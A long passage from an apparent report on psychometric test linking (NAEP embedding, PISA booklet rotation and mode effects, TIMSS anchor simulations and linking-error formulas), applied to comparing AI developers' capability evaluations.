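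The 70-point figure is only a rough guide to embedded blocks, because McLaughlin predicted pupils' NAEP scores from their results on four states' own tests, according to the National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999), the earlier study for Congress. Most of the error was prediction error, which had a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points. NAEP's own measurement error was 9 or 10 points in three of the four states, which alone would give an interval of about 35 to 39 points. Embedded blocks would avoid much of the prediction error, because pupils would answer real NAEP questions, but the new setting would add other errors. The earlier committee thought six blocks would probably place a pupil with reasonable precision, though that would double the testing time.

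### An item bank from which states choose

In the item-bank design, states choose questions from a large national collection, and analysts have already estimated each question's difficulty from a national sample of pupils. A state picks as many questions as it likes, usually to match its curriculum, and scatters them through its test or groups them in blocks. It also sets the date, time limits and other testing conditions. Each pupil again gets two scores, and the national one can come from the bank's questions alone or from those questions and some of the state's that are linked to them.

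States get well-made, pretested questions, keep full control of their tests, and spend no time on material that doesn't interest them. But the committee considered the design very poorly suited to comparing pupils in different states, mainly because each state is free to choose which questions it uses.

Suppose one state teaches algebra in eighth grade, another teaches probability, and each picks questions on what it teaches. Pupils in both states will probably score higher than they would on a representative sample of the question bank, even if nobody meant to gain an advantage. The two national scores will also measure different skills. A state that did want an advantage could avoid the questions its pupils find hard.

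Free choice also makes the difficulty estimates less accurate over time. Teachers can spend more time on the material their state has chosen and less on the rest, which makes the chosen questions easier than the national sample suggested and the others harder. To correct this kind of problem, a state would have to try out its whole test elsewhere a year in advance or delay scores by several months while analysts studied the results.

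### The three conclusions and the reasons for them

The National Research Council committee concluded that embedding part of a national test would not give valid, reliable and comparable scores for individual pupils if the embedded material differed substantially from the full national test, or if states ran their tests substantially differently from the national programme. It also concluded that a complete national test could provide a common measure if it produced individual scores and every state gave it under the same standard conditions. Finally, it concluded that embedding reduces testing time but is often complex and burdensome, and may compromise security. The committee did not recommend ways to improve partial embedding because it considered some of the obstacles intractable.

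One obstacle was the small amount of embedded material. Pupils of similar ability do well on different questions, so a short extract gives unstable scores. It may also leave out an important part of the subject. The National Academies' *Environment for Embedding* gives an example from Iowa, where eighth-grade mathematics scores rose from 1978 to the early 1990s and then stayed fairly level if analysts left out a computation test, but fell steadily after 1991 if they included it.

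States also had different rules about extra time and other help for pupils with special needs, and they tested at different times of year. The committee estimated that a three-month difference in testing date could change a state's average fourth-grade reading score by up to 16 points, as much as the gap between the states ranked 5th and 31st.

Differences in stakes could be just as misleading. If one state required a certain score for graduation and another barely used the scores, pupils with equal scores might know very different amounts. High stakes can raise scores by leading pupils and teachers to work harder, so that pupils learn more, but they can also lead teachers to drill pupils on the test's particular questions, which raises scores more than knowledge of the subject.

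The committee expected high stakes to make any link between state and national tests less stable over time. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, found that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores from 2009 to 2024, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. At that rate, a link would be off by a quarter of a standard deviation after ten years. Coaching may explain part of the difference, but state tests and NAEP also cover different material.

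Security would depend on the least careful state. If one state used a question in March and another used it in late April, pupils and teachers in the second state could learn it in time to prepare. Some states published all their questions every year, while others published none. If even one state published the common questions, every state would need new ones the next year. States could solve some problems by agreeing, for example, to test on the same dates, but the committee thought differences in use, motivation and security might be insurmountable.

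### Four precautions against context effects

The committee also reviewed research on context effects. Their size varied a great deal, sometimes for unknown reasons, so the research showed that they could be large but not how large they would be in a given test. The committee listed four precautions:

1. Keep blocks of questions intact, with the same directions and administration.
2. Keep each question or block in the same relative position in the testing session.
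3. Keep the test's length and difficulty the same.
4. Leave the wording and format of each question unchanged.

The study warned that these precautions might not remove context effects completely. Putting a block at the start of a test avoids tiredness, for example, but pupils may still react to unfamiliar instructions or to the prospect of a longer session. The precautions are also hard to combine with embedding, since a block added to a state's own test no longer has its original surroundings. Georgia had followed few of the precautions, splitting its block and putting it at the end of a much longer test.

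### Group averages and the difficulty of standards

The committee had little time to consider group averages and left open whether embedding could estimate them for schools, districts or states. Some errors shrink in a group average, because pupils' good and bad days tend to cancel out and different pupils can take different blocks, so the group covers more of the test. But if a state tests late in the year or excludes many weak pupils, its average will be wrong however many pupils it tests.

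Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018), in *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*, later found that linking tests could work fairly well for averages, although they used no embedded questions. They used each state's NAEP results to put its school districts' state-test scores on the NAEP scale, then compared these estimates with the actual averages for up to 20 large urban districts that NAEP had tested directly. The correlation was 0.95, and the typical error was about 4 points, which they considered too large for fine distinctions between districts in different states. Bolt (2021), in *Commentary on Reardon, Kalogrides, and Ho's “Validation Methods”*, described the results as preliminary support for using such links in research.

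The committee was more hopeful about using embedded questions to compare the difficulty of standards. Louisiana had included blocks of published NAEP questions in a trial of its new state test, placed both sets of questions on one scale and concluded that its standards were at least as difficult as NAEP's. This comparison requires a weaker link between the tests, because two standards can be equally difficult even if the tests measure different things and different pupils do well on them.

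The federal government now compares states' standards without embedding any questions. If 70% of a state's pupils meet its standard, Yee and Cramer treat the NAEP score that 70% of its pupils reach as equivalent to that standard. Among the 32 states with full data, the highest and lowest standards for eighth-grade mathematics in 2022 were 52 points apart, compared with 37 points between NAEP's Basic and Proficient levels. The method needs results from a large group of pupils on both tests, so it would be difficult to apply to a developer with only one or two models to test.

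### The three designs for AI developers

In the double-duty design, every AI developer would run a complete common suite under one agreed set-up, separately from its own tests, and could count the relevant common tasks towards its own thresholds. The committee found this design workable for schools, and it may suit AI better. The main reason to shorten a school test is to save pupils' time, but a developer can run a long test on many copies of a model at once. Computing and staff time would still cost money, and every developer's systems would handle the entire secret suite.

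The equivalent of the NAEP-blocks design is a fixed block of anchor tasks inside each host suite. This exposes less material and prevents developers from choosing the tasks that suit them, but a short block may leave out much of what the suites test. If the anchors came from a government institute's own evaluation suite, sharing them could also compromise that suite, as the committee feared would happen to NAEP.

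Each developer would pick tasks of known difficulty from the item bank. Developers already choose which tests to report, usually without any common scale. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how companies can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out the others. For dangerous capabilities, low scores are more convenient, so a company may prefer to publish the benchmarks on which its models do poorly.

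Suppose a bank holds 40 tasks, and task-by-model interactions have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. If a developer reports only the 20 tasks on which its model does worst relative to their difficulty, the model's estimated ability will fall by about 0.4 logits, half the gap between Models A and B in the earlier example. Reporting only the worst ten will lower it by about 0.6. Linking error shrinks with more anchors, but picking the worst 200 tasks from a bank of 400 would still lower the estimate by about 0.4. A custodian could prevent this bias by choosing each developer's tasks at random.

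### Where models differ from pupils

Some of the committee's objections are weaker for AI. Models don't get tired, and the time of year doesn't matter if the developer tests a fixed version, which doesn't learn during the school year as students do.

Running a model repeatedly averages out luck, much as testing many pupils does for a state's score, but it doesn't correct for poor tools or a short time limit that affect every run. The result is still one examinee's score, so the committee's doubts about individual scores apply quite directly to AI models.

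Developers control the testing conditions, as states did, and have a direct interest in the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that a company can make a model look less dangerous by reporting results only with safeguards in place. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with that standard and finds that the reports vary considerably in what they disclose.

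Using the same test does not guarantee comparable results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results on AI benchmarks of all kinds. Only one party reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Reports often leave out settings that could explain such differences, so a shared block would need an agreed set-up and a full record of how each developer ran it.

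Developers might get more use from comparing thresholds, as Louisiana did, than from scoring individual models precisely. But Louisiana's comparison drew on many pupils who answered both sets of questions. If a developer tested only one model, its suite might look harder than the anchors just because that model was unusually weak on the suite. Developers would need to run several models on both, preferably including models from other companies.

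Keeping the anchor tasks secret would be at least as hard as it was for the states. Companies release models throughout the year, so a task that leaked after one company's test could end up in another company's training data before that second company's next release. If one company had to publish its test questions, all the others would need new anchors.

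## PISA: rotating the position of common questions, and embedding them in a test for schools

To limit context effects, the National Research Council committee advised testers to keep each common question in the same position. The designers of PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, instead move questions around so that each one appears equally often early and late in the test.

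The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run PISA since 2000 to compare how well 15-year-olds in different countries read, do mathematics and understand science. It set the scale to have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so ten points is a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Why pupils get different booklets

Each round of PISA has about 150 to 200 questions, far more than a pupil could answer in the two hours available. The OECD therefore groups the questions into clusters, combines the clusters into booklets and gives each pupil one booklet at random. Each cluster appears in several booklets, so the shared clusters link the booklets just as anchor tasks link suites.

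Students are assigned booklets at random, so the groups should be about equally able and have similar average results. In 2000, however, the averages differed by up to a quarter of a standard deviation, or 25 points, according to *On the importance of using balanced booklet designs in PISA* (Frey and Bernhardt, 2012). By a common rule of thumb, students gain 30 to 40 points in reading in a year.

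The most likely cause was a position effect. For most clusters, the later they came in a booklet, the fewer pupils answered correctly. Some clusters may also have become easier or harder because of the material just before them (a carry-over effect).

### A balanced design

In 2003 the OECD switched to a balanced design with 13 booklets of four clusters each. It uses a smaller version for the PISA-based Test for Schools, a separate test that lets a school compare its pupils with PISA's results for whole countries. The OECD's *PISA-based Test for Schools Technical Report 2022* (2022) describes seven booklets of three clusters each. The table shows which booklet has each cluster in first, second and third position:

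| Cluster | Comes first in | Comes second in | Comes third in |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Booklet 1 | Booklet 7 | Booklet 5 |
| R2 | Booklet 6 | Booklet 5 | Booklet 3 |
| M1 | Booklet 4 | Booklet 3 | Booklet 1 |
| M2 | Booklet 3 | Booklet 2 | Booklet 7 |
| S1 | Booklet 7 | Booklet 6 | Booklet 4 |
| S2 | Booklet 5 | Booklet 4 | Booklet 2 |
| RSM | Booklet 2 | Booklet 1 | Booklet 6 |

R stands for reading, M for mathematics and S for science, and the RSM cluster mixes all three. Cluster R1 comes first in booklet 1, second in booklet 7 and third in booklet 5. Every other cluster also appears once in each position, and any two clusters appear together in exactly one booklet.

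Suppose that pupils' results fall by 0.1 logits with each later position. A cluster then loses nothing in first position, 0.1 in second and 0.2 in third, an average of 0.1. This average is the same for all seven clusters, so position makes none look harder than another. If every pupil took the clusters in the same order, the last cluster would look 0.2 logits harder than it should relative to the first.

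The booklets can still differ in difficulty. Frey and Bernhardt report that the largest gap between one booklet and the average of all booklets was 26.7 points in 2000, before the balanced design, and 37.2, 40.4 and 31.1 points in the next three rounds. These gaps do not distort a country's average, because its pupils take all the booklets in roughly equal numbers. To protect comparisons between smaller groups, the OECD applies a booklet correction, which adjusts for a booklet's difficulty by the same amount for every pupil who took it.

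Carry-over effects are harder to balance. R1 and M1 appear together only in booklet 1, where R1 comes first, so the design cannot show what would happen if M1 came before R1.

### What balance does not correct

A balanced design treats all clusters alike, but position may still affect some pupils more than others. Suppose that pupils in one country lose 0.1 logits with each later position and pupils in another lose 0.3. With the seven booklets above, the first country's average would be 0.1 logits lower than if every cluster came first, and the second country's would be 0.3 lower. The second country would therefore look 0.2 logits weaker relative to the first than it would on a test too short for position to matter.

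Whether this is an error depends on what the test is meant to measure. Frey and Bernhardt argue that PISA measures what pupils can do during two hours of testing, which may be less than the best they can do. If stamina is part of the skill being tested, the score should reflect the extra loss.

Frey and Bernhardt tested how much balance matters by reanalysing the 2006 answers of 39,573 German pupils. They removed the two booklets that ended with a reading cluster and repeated the usual analysis, including the booklet correction. Germany's reading average rose by about six points, or about two months of schooling. Deleting the same share of answers at random hardly changed it. Mathematics and science stayed almost balanced after the removal, and their results mostly changed by less than a point.

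The change of booklets did not affect all pupils equally. After Frey and Bernhardt allowed for differences such as parents' occupation and type of school, the reading gap between pupils with an immigrant background and other pupils was about 12 points wider with the balanced booklets than with the unbalanced ones. A correction that assumes every pupil responds to a booklet in the same way cannot remove such a difference. The reading gap between girls and boys narrowed from 47 to 35 points in Brandenburg but widened from 29 to 37 in Hamburg. Across Germany, the change had no clear effect on the gender gap, so some of the changes in individual states may be due to chance.

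The usual statistical checks would not have revealed the problem. The model fitted the unbalanced data slightly better than the data with random deletions, perhaps because removing late clusters also removes answers that the model fits poorly. Analysts therefore have to check the design itself.

Balance also applies only within one round of testing, because PISA concentrates on a different subject each time and a repeated cluster can have different neighbours from one round to the next. Mazzeo and von Davier recommended in 2008 that the OECD put only one subject in each booklet, as NAEP did, because they had seen no comparable booklet effects in NAEP. But with the same number of pupils, fewer would have answered questions in each subject.

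### The move from paper to computer

In 2015 most countries switched PISA from paper to computer. Rotation could not correct for this change, because every pupil in those countries worked on a computer, whatever order their clusters came in. To compare the results with earlier rounds, the OECD needed pupils who had taken the same questions on paper at about the same time.

*The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* (OECD, 2016) describes a 2014 field trial in which schools randomly assigned pupils to old questions on paper, the same questions on computer, or new questions on computer. A question's position in the test tended to matter less on computer, so a correction for position worked out on paper would not necessarily suit the computer version.

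The OECD then compared several models of the effect of switching to a computer. In the simplest, the switch changed the difficulty of every question by the same amount. A model with a separate shift for each question fitted better. Most of these shifts made questions harder on computer, but some made them easier. Adding a separate skill at working on computers to the model made almost no difference to pupils' scores.

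The OECD therefore used the questions with no significant shift to link the results to earlier rounds, and assigned the others a new difficulty on computer. It applied the same adjustments in every country. After this correction, only three of 57 national samples showed a significant difference between paper and computer in science. But the OECD acknowledged that the samples were too small to detect small or moderate differences and could not support conclusions about individual countries.

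*Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* (Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the correction was adequate for Germany. In the German trial, pupils who took the test on computer scored 0.23 standard deviations lower in science than pupils who took it on paper. They still scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on the 56 of 77 science questions that the OECD considered unaffected by the switch to computer. A question can be equally hard in both versions on average across countries and still be harder on computer in one of them.

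Robitzsch and colleagues then used the trial as a bridge study. They linked its paper results to earlier rounds and its computer results to 2015, assuming that the two randomly assigned groups were equally able. The table shows the estimated change in Germany's average from 2012 to 2015, in PISA points. The ranges come from different statistical methods.

| Estimate | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
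| OECD's published results | −15 | −8 |
| German data, all repeated questions, no bridge | −13 to −21 | −12 to −16 |
| German data, only questions the OECD considered unaffected | −10 to −18 | −1 to −9 |
| German data, with the field trial as a bridge | +4 to +7 | −1 to +2 |

With the bridge, the apparent decline in science became a small rise that could easily be chance. The size of the correction is uncertain because only about 340 pupils took science questions in each version, and the 0.23 difference had a standard error of 0.08, or roughly eight PISA points. Even so, the switch to computers probably explains much of the decline. Average science results across OECD countries also fell by eight points in the same round.

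A dispute followed over how far the trial could support such conclusions. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison?* (2018) reports education researcher John Jerrim's analysis of trial data from Germany, Sweden and Ireland, in which pupils on computer sometimes scored about 20 points lower than pupils on paper. Yuri Belfali of the OECD replied, in Tes' *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*, that the trial was not designed to measure such effects in individual countries. This is a good reason not to treat any country's figure as precise, but it also weakens the case for applying one correction everywhere, because the OECD used the same small samples to check whether a single correction was suitable.

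### PISA questions in a different test

The PISA-based Test for Schools is a successful example of embedding common questions in another test, although the OECD designed that test to include them. PISA ordinarily reports results for countries, while the school test reports results for individual schools on the same scale, using mostly different questions.

The Australian Council for Educational Research, which had developed questions for PISA from 2000 to 2012, wrote 420 new questions for the school test. It tried them out alongside 63 PISA questions in schools in Australia, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The final test has 141 of its own questions, with 47 in reading, 40 in mathematics and 54 in science.

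That trial was for a paper test. When the school test moved to computers, the OECD ran a new linking study in late 2019. Okubo and colleagues (2021), in *PISA-Based Test for Schools*, describe how they designed new booklets that combined the school test's own questions with anchor questions from earlier rounds of PISA. More than 95,000 pupils in Brazil, Russia, Spain and the United States took the test. The technical report describes the number of PISA questions used for linking as comparatively small.

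Okubo and colleagues used fixed calibration, keeping the PISA questions at their existing values on the PISA scale. Suppose an anchor question has a fixed difficulty of 0.5 logits and a group of pupils solves it half the time. Under the Rasch model, the group's ability is then also 0.5 logits. If the same pupils solve a new question 73% of the time, which is a logit of about 1, that question's difficulty is about −0.5 logits. The actual analysis used many questions at once and also estimated how sharply each one separated abler pupils from less able ones.

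Once the new questions have values on the PISA scale, later pupils can get PISA scores by answering only those questions, so a school doesn't need to give the PISA anchors every time.

The OECD's technical report describes several checks on the questions:

- Analysts look at how many pupils answer each question correctly and whether pupils with high total scores tend to do better on it. An unexpected result can reveal a bad translation, a marking error or a fault in the software.
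- In linking studies, they test whether the questions measure the same ability in each country.
- When a new country or language joins, they compare pupils' answers at each level of ability with what the model predicts. They flag a question if the typical gap exceeds 0.12, or 12 percentage points for a question marked right or wrong. They can then drop the question there or give it a separate difficulty.

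Okubo and colleagues concluded that the new values were reliable and comparable between countries, and that the school test could give valid scores on the PISA scale. But as in Georgia, these checks could miss a context effect shared by all the anchors. If every PISA question were 0.1 logits harder in the new booklets, schools would later look 0.1 logits weaker than they should. Giving PISA's own booklets to a comparable group of pupils would be a stronger check.

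For a similar reason, the OECD advises against directly comparing results from the paper and computer versions of the school test. It has linked both versions to PISA, but it did not investigate the effect of switching from paper to computer.

### Why embedding was workable here

The National Research Council committee had doubted that embedded questions could give comparable scores when states chose their own content and testing conditions. The OECD avoided much of this problem because it controlled both tests. It based the school test on PISA's framework, the document that defines what each subject covers and how to test it, so the anchors and the new questions were meant to measure the same abilities. Using an organisation that had written questions for PISA probably made the two sets of questions more alike.

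The OECD also sets the testing conditions. Test administrators follow a script and should preferably not work at the school. Pupils get balanced booklets at random, and the linking study had enough pupils to estimate each question's difficulty well.

The results also have a more modest purpose than the scores Congress wanted, because they describe schools rather than individual pupils. A school qualifies for a report only if at least 42 pupils, and at least 80% of those selected, give valid answers. But averaging over that many pupils does not reduce linking error, because a poor choice of anchors affects every school that uses the link.

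### Position and context for AI models

AI developers can often avoid position effects by starting each task in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. They then don't need rotating booklets.

Order can matter when tasks share a conversation or memory. A model might reuse a method it worked out earlier, or do worse because a long conversation distracts it. A series of suspicious requests might also make it more likely to refuse an anchor that it would have answered if asked alone. Saved notes and files left on a test computer can act as memory even if the developer opens a new conversation for each task, so the developer has to clear these too to get independent results.

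Some evaluations need a long shared session because they partly measure the ability to keep working through a series of tasks. In these evaluations, developers could rotate blocks of tasks as the OECD does. They could also give one model all seven booklets, each in a separate session, and estimate that model's own position effect. The OECD gives each pupil only one booklet, so it has to compare different pupils. The full set would take 21 block runs, compared with seven if the model took each block once.

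Running tasks in separate sessions does not remove the effects of instructions, tools or computing budgets. If a developer always uses the same tools, moving the anchors within its suite will not show what those tools contribute, just as rotating clusters could not show the effect of PISA's computers. Measuring the tools' contribution would take a bridge study. The German results are also a reason not to choose "unaffected" anchors based on an average over many models, because a change that makes no difference on average may still affect the model being tested.

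The school test suggests a way to use secret anchors less often. Once a developer has linked its own tasks to the common scale, it could test later models on those tasks alone and bring back the anchors only when the suite or set-up changes. But developers change their suites often, and each new task would have to be linked to the scale. A developer might have only three or four models from which to estimate a new task's difficulty, whereas the OECD could use the answers of more than 95,000 pupils for its new questions.

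## How many anchors: simulations of embedding international questions in national tests

The number of anchors needed to keep linking error small depends on how much each anchor's difficulty changes between groups. Rules of thumb usually omit this, and a simulation of national tests that borrow international questions suggests that the number of anchors alone is a poor guide to linking error.

### Where linking error comes from

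Suppose that two groups answer the same anchors. Under the Rasch model, each anchor gives its own estimate of the gap in ability, which is the difference between the groups' logits on that anchor. If an anchor is 0.3 logits harder for the second group than for equally able members of the first, its estimate of the gap is 0.3 too large. Analysts average over all the anchors, so:

estimated gap = true gap + average shift in difficulty

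Suppose the shifts are independent, have a standard deviation of τ, and would average zero over a very large number of anchors. The sum of *n* shifts then has a variance of *n*τ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves τ²/*n*. The linking error is the square root of that:

linking error = τ / √*n*

*Linking Error in the 2PL Model* (Robitzsch, 2023) gives this formula for the Rasch model and extends it to the two-parameter model. If τ is 0.5 logits, the linking error is 0.16 logits with 10 anchors, 0.11 with 20 and 0.08 with 40, so halving the error takes four times as many anchors.

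The number of examinees does not appear in the formula. Testing more people reduces a different error, which comes from who happened to take the test. Suppose τ is 0.5, ability within each group has a standard deviation of one logit, and all the anchors are of medium difficulty. With 20 anchors and 500 pupils in each group, the two errors together come to about 0.13 logits. With 5,000 pupils per group the total falls to 0.11, and it would stay there with a million. Doubling the anchors to 40 with 500 pupils per group lowers the total from 0.13 to 0.10. For AI models, the shifts come from task-by-model interactions.

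The formula also assumes that each anchor shifts independently, which is doubtful when several questions share a reading passage or a diagram. If pupils in one country know the passage's subject, all its questions become easier for them together. Robitzsch therefore splits the variance of the shifts into a part that belongs to the set and a part that belongs to the single question. For sets of equal size:

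linking error² = (variance between sets / number of sets) + (variance within sets / number of anchors)

If 20 anchors come in four sets of five, each set based on one passage, with τ still at 0.5 and half the variance at the set level, the linking error is 0.19 logits instead of 0.11. Seven unrelated anchors would give about the same error. Writing more questions for the same four passages could never bring it below 0.18. Tasks for AI models that share a scenario or a code base could have the same problem.

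In practice, analysts have to estimate τ from the anchors themselves. *Estimating linking error in PIRLS* (Martin, Mullis and colleagues, 2012) describes how PISA did this in its early rounds. The analysts estimated the anchors' difficulties separately in each round, set the average difficulty in each round to zero, and calculated how much each anchor's difficulty had changed. This method treats the anchors as a random sample of all the questions that could have been anchors. Setting both averages to zero also cancels any shift that all the anchors share, so the reported linking error leaves out shared context effects.

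### A simulated national test

The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) runs two large surveys of schoolchildren, TIMSS in mathematics and science and PIRLS in reading. After each TIMSS round it publishes about 40% of the questions. Some countries are interested in using such questions in their national tests to report results on the international scale without paying for a full international survey.

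Hastedt and Desa (2015) tested this idea by simulation in *Linking Errors Between Two Populations and Tests*. They started from the 36 multiple-choice questions that the IEA had released from the 2011 fourth-grade mathematics test. They then chose three countries where many of these questions were unusually easy or hard for pupils of a given ability: Botswana and Honduras, with five such questions each, and Tunisia, with seven.

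For each country they simulated a national test of 70 multiple-choice questions, with 10, 20 or 30 of them taken from TIMSS as anchors. They kept the number of pupils fixed at 4,000 each for Botswana and Honduras and 5,000 for Tunisia, so only the anchors varied. They generated 50 sets of answers for each country and each number of anchors, calibrated the national and international tests separately, and used the anchors to put the national results on the TIMSS scale.

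The table compares each country's real TIMSS average with the average estimated from its simulated national test. The linking error is in brackets. On this scale, 100 points was originally one standard deviation.

| Country | Real TIMSS average | 10 anchors | 20 anchors | 30 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 419 | 442 (9.1) | 412 (2.8) | 410 (1.1) |
| Honduras | 396 | 434 (10.1) | 374 (5.3) | 376 (2.8) |
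| Tunisia | 359 | 449 (6.5) | 380 (5.0) | 409 (6.1) |

With ten anchors, the national tests overestimated every country's average, and Tunisia appeared strongest, although it was actually the weakest of the three. In the real survey, 35% of Tunisian pupils reached the lowest TIMSS benchmark, 400 points, compared with 70% in the simulation. The simulated figure fell to 39% with 20 anchors but rose to 54% with 30.

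Hastedt and Desa considered the linking errors roughly acceptable with 30 or more anchors, though most were still larger than those of the international surveys. They still advised countries against using released questions to link their tests to an international scale. Eight of the nine estimates differed significantly from the real averages. The exception was Botswana's estimate with 20 anchors. With 30 anchors, Botswana's estimate was slightly further from the real average and the linking error was smaller, so the difference was significant.

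### What the simulation can support

Going from 10 to 30 anchors cut the linking error by 88% in Botswana, 72% in Honduras and only 6% in Tunisia. If only the number of anchors mattered, the error would have fallen by 42% in each country.

The linking error fell faster than the square root of the number of anchors would predict, partly because Hastedt and Desa put all of a country's problem questions into every version of its test. In Honduras these five questions made up half of the ten anchors but only a sixth of the 30. If the added questions were perfectly stable, the error would be inversely proportional to the number of anchors rather than to its square root. It would fall from 10.1 points with ten anchors to 5.1 with 20 and 3.4 with 30, close to the simulated 5.3 and 2.8. Because the longer blocks also had better questions on average, a country that added questions of the same mixed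 quality as its first ten should expect a smaller improvement.

The simulation also used only one set of anchors of each size per country. Its 50 repetitions show how results vary when different simulated pupils answer the same anchors, but not how they would vary with different anchors. Tunisia's result may have been worse with 30 anchors than with 20 because of which ten questions were added.

The gaps between the estimated and real averages are harder to interpret. Tunisia's 90-point error with ten anchors is about 14 times its linking error, too large to be explained by random shifts of the size that the linking error implies. The gaps may come from the simulated pupils as well as from the anchors. Hastedt and Desa gave Tunisia's simulated pupils an average ability of −0.73 logits and Botswana's −1.54, although Botswana's real pupils scored 60 points higher than Tunisia's.

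The three countries are also unfavourable cases, because Hastedt and Desa picked them for their unstable questions. They acknowledge that higher-achieving countries might give different results. However, the simulated conditions were more favourable than those of a real national test, because the simulation did not model changes in timing, instructions and surrounding questions.

### What the international surveys do

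The IEA uses far more anchors to link successive rounds of its own surveys. TIMSS and PIRLS are designed so that each round shares about 60% of its questions with the next. The 2007 and 2011 eighth-grade TIMSS tests shared 126 questions in mathematics and 125 in science. The fourth-grade tests shared 103 and 100.

Martin and colleagues compare the linking errors of several such links, all on scales with a standard deviation of 100:

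| Link | Common questions | Linking error in points |
|---|---|---|
| PISA reading and science, 2000 to 2006 | 22 to 28 | 3.1 to 5.3 |
| PISA mathematics, 2003 to 2006 | 48 | 1.4 |
| PIRLS reading, 2001 to 2006 | 49 | 1.1 on average |

Martin and colleagues conclude that measuring trends reliably depends mainly on having enough common questions. The formula suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Going from 28 anchors to 48 should reduce linking error by about a quarter, and going from 22 to 48 by about a third. Even the smallest error for PISA reading and science, 3.1 points, would be above 2 points with 48 anchors. The difficulty of the mathematics questions must also have been more stable, perhaps partly because reading questions share passages. PISA's analysts changed their formula in 2006 to account for questions grouped this way.

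The PIRLS figure also differs slightly in what it measures, which is the precision of the difference between two averages for each country. The analysts scored the pupils' 2001 answers twice, once with the question difficulties estimated in 2001 and once with those re-estimated in 2006. For most countries, the average moved by less than half a point. Morocco's average, which was the lowest, moved by 3.3 points, so a link can work well for most groups and less well for one far from the average.

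Even a small linking error can change a conclusion. Lithuania's reading average fell by about six points between 2001 and 2006. The fall was statistically significant when the analysts ignored linking error, but not when they included it. Lithuania was the only one of 28 countries and provinces whose result changed in this way. PIRLS still increased the number of common questions to 75 for the next round.

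Later PISA figures are not directly comparable with these. According to *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024), the method PISA adopted in 2015 reflects different kinds of uncertainty from the old one and does not generalise it. Anyone comparing a published linking error with a target for a new anchor block would need to check which method produced it.

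### Twenty questions, or 20% of the test

A common rule of thumb is that anchors should number at least 20 or make up at least 20% of the test. It probably comes from Angoff's *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984), first published in 1971 as a chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement*. Pibal and Cesnik (2011), in *Evaluating the Quantity-Quality Trade-off in the Selection of Anchor Items*, trace a recommendation of 20–25% to books by Wright and Stone (1979) and Hambleton and colleagues (1991), but find no clear agreement on the ideal number. Smith and Kramer (1992) argued that even one question could be enough.

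The 20% rule seems to rest on experience with conventional tests, whose versions are very similar to each other. In the formula, linking error depends on the number of anchors but not on the length of the test, so it gives no reason to set the number as a percentage. A 20% share means eight anchors in a test of 40 questions and 40 anchors in a test of 200. With the same τ, the link with eight anchors would have more than twice the error of the link with 40. A percentage may still be useful because a longer test usually covers more topics, which its anchors have to represent.

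The fixed number, 20, is easier to defend, but it too depends on τ. Rearranging the formula gives the number of anchors needed for a chosen linking error:

number of anchors = (τ / linking error)²

To get a linking error of 0.1 logits, a designer needs 7 anchors if τ is 0.25, but 25 anchors if τ is 0.5 and 100 if τ is 1. Hastedt and Desa's tests with 20 anchors, which had 29% of their questions in common, met both versions of the rule, but their linking errors still ranged from 2.8 to 5.3 points.

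Studies of real examinations also show that the value of a longer anchor depends on the circumstances. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 techniques for linking scores, using candidates' answers to 1,000 examinations set by two Cambridge examination boards. They divided each examination into two overlapping versions and assigned each version to a different group of candidates. The versions shared 18%, 25%, 33% or 40% of their marks. The shortest anchor averaged between six and seven marks out of 36, and the longest about 16 out of 41. Because every candidate had taken the whole examination, Benton and Carroll could check each technique's result against a comparison based on all the candidates.

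The simulations show the effect of anchor length on a technique that adjusts score distributions to allow for differences between the groups' results on the anchor. When the groups differed greatly in ability and each had 2,000 candidates, lengthening the anchor from 18% to 40% reduced the typical error from 6.5% of the available marks to 3.3%. With 50 candidates in each group, the error fell only from 8.1% to 6.8%. When the researchers assigned candidates to the groups at random, the longer anchor made almost no difference in the larger samples, because there was hardly any gap in ability to measure.

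The choice of technique often mattered as much as the anchor length. An extension of the Rasch model that allows for questions worth several marks was much less sensitive to the conditions, with errors that often differed by no more than one percentage point between them. Benton and Carroll suggest this kind of model could be a good default. They also warn against comparing the anchor lengths too exactly, because they drew a new set of questions for each length.

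The errors in this study are probably smaller than those of a link between two separately designed tests, because the anchors' context did not change. Both versions came from one examination that candidates had taken in one sitting, so the anchors had the same surroundings, instructions and time limit for everyone.

Shorter anchors appear to be enough for some testing programmes. Wang, Qian and Lee (2013), in *Exploring Alternative Test Form Linking Designs With Modified Equating Sample Size*, halved both the length of the anchor given to each sample of test-takers and the number of people answering each anchor question, from about 2,000 to about 1,000. This made no practical difference to the link or the final scores. But this was an established programme with a pool of calibrated questions, where τ may well have been small.

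### Anchors of medium difficulty

Designers also have to decide how hard the anchors should be. Traditionally, they make the anchor block a miniature of the whole test, with the same mix of topics and range of difficulty. In 2006, Sinharay and Holland proposed using anchors that cover the same topics but are all of roughly medium difficulty.

The argument for medium difficulty is that very easy and very hard questions provide little information about most examinees. Under the Rasch model, a question two logits above or below an examinee's ability provides less than half as much information as one that matches it. In *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* (2012), Sinharay, Haberman and colleagues showed mathematically that medium-difficulty anchors give the highest correlation between anchor scores and whole-test scores under several such models. Trierweiler, Lewis and Smith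 objected in 2016 that this does not hold generally. Sinharay replied in 2018 that some of the situations they considered were unrealistic, and that both designs could be useful.

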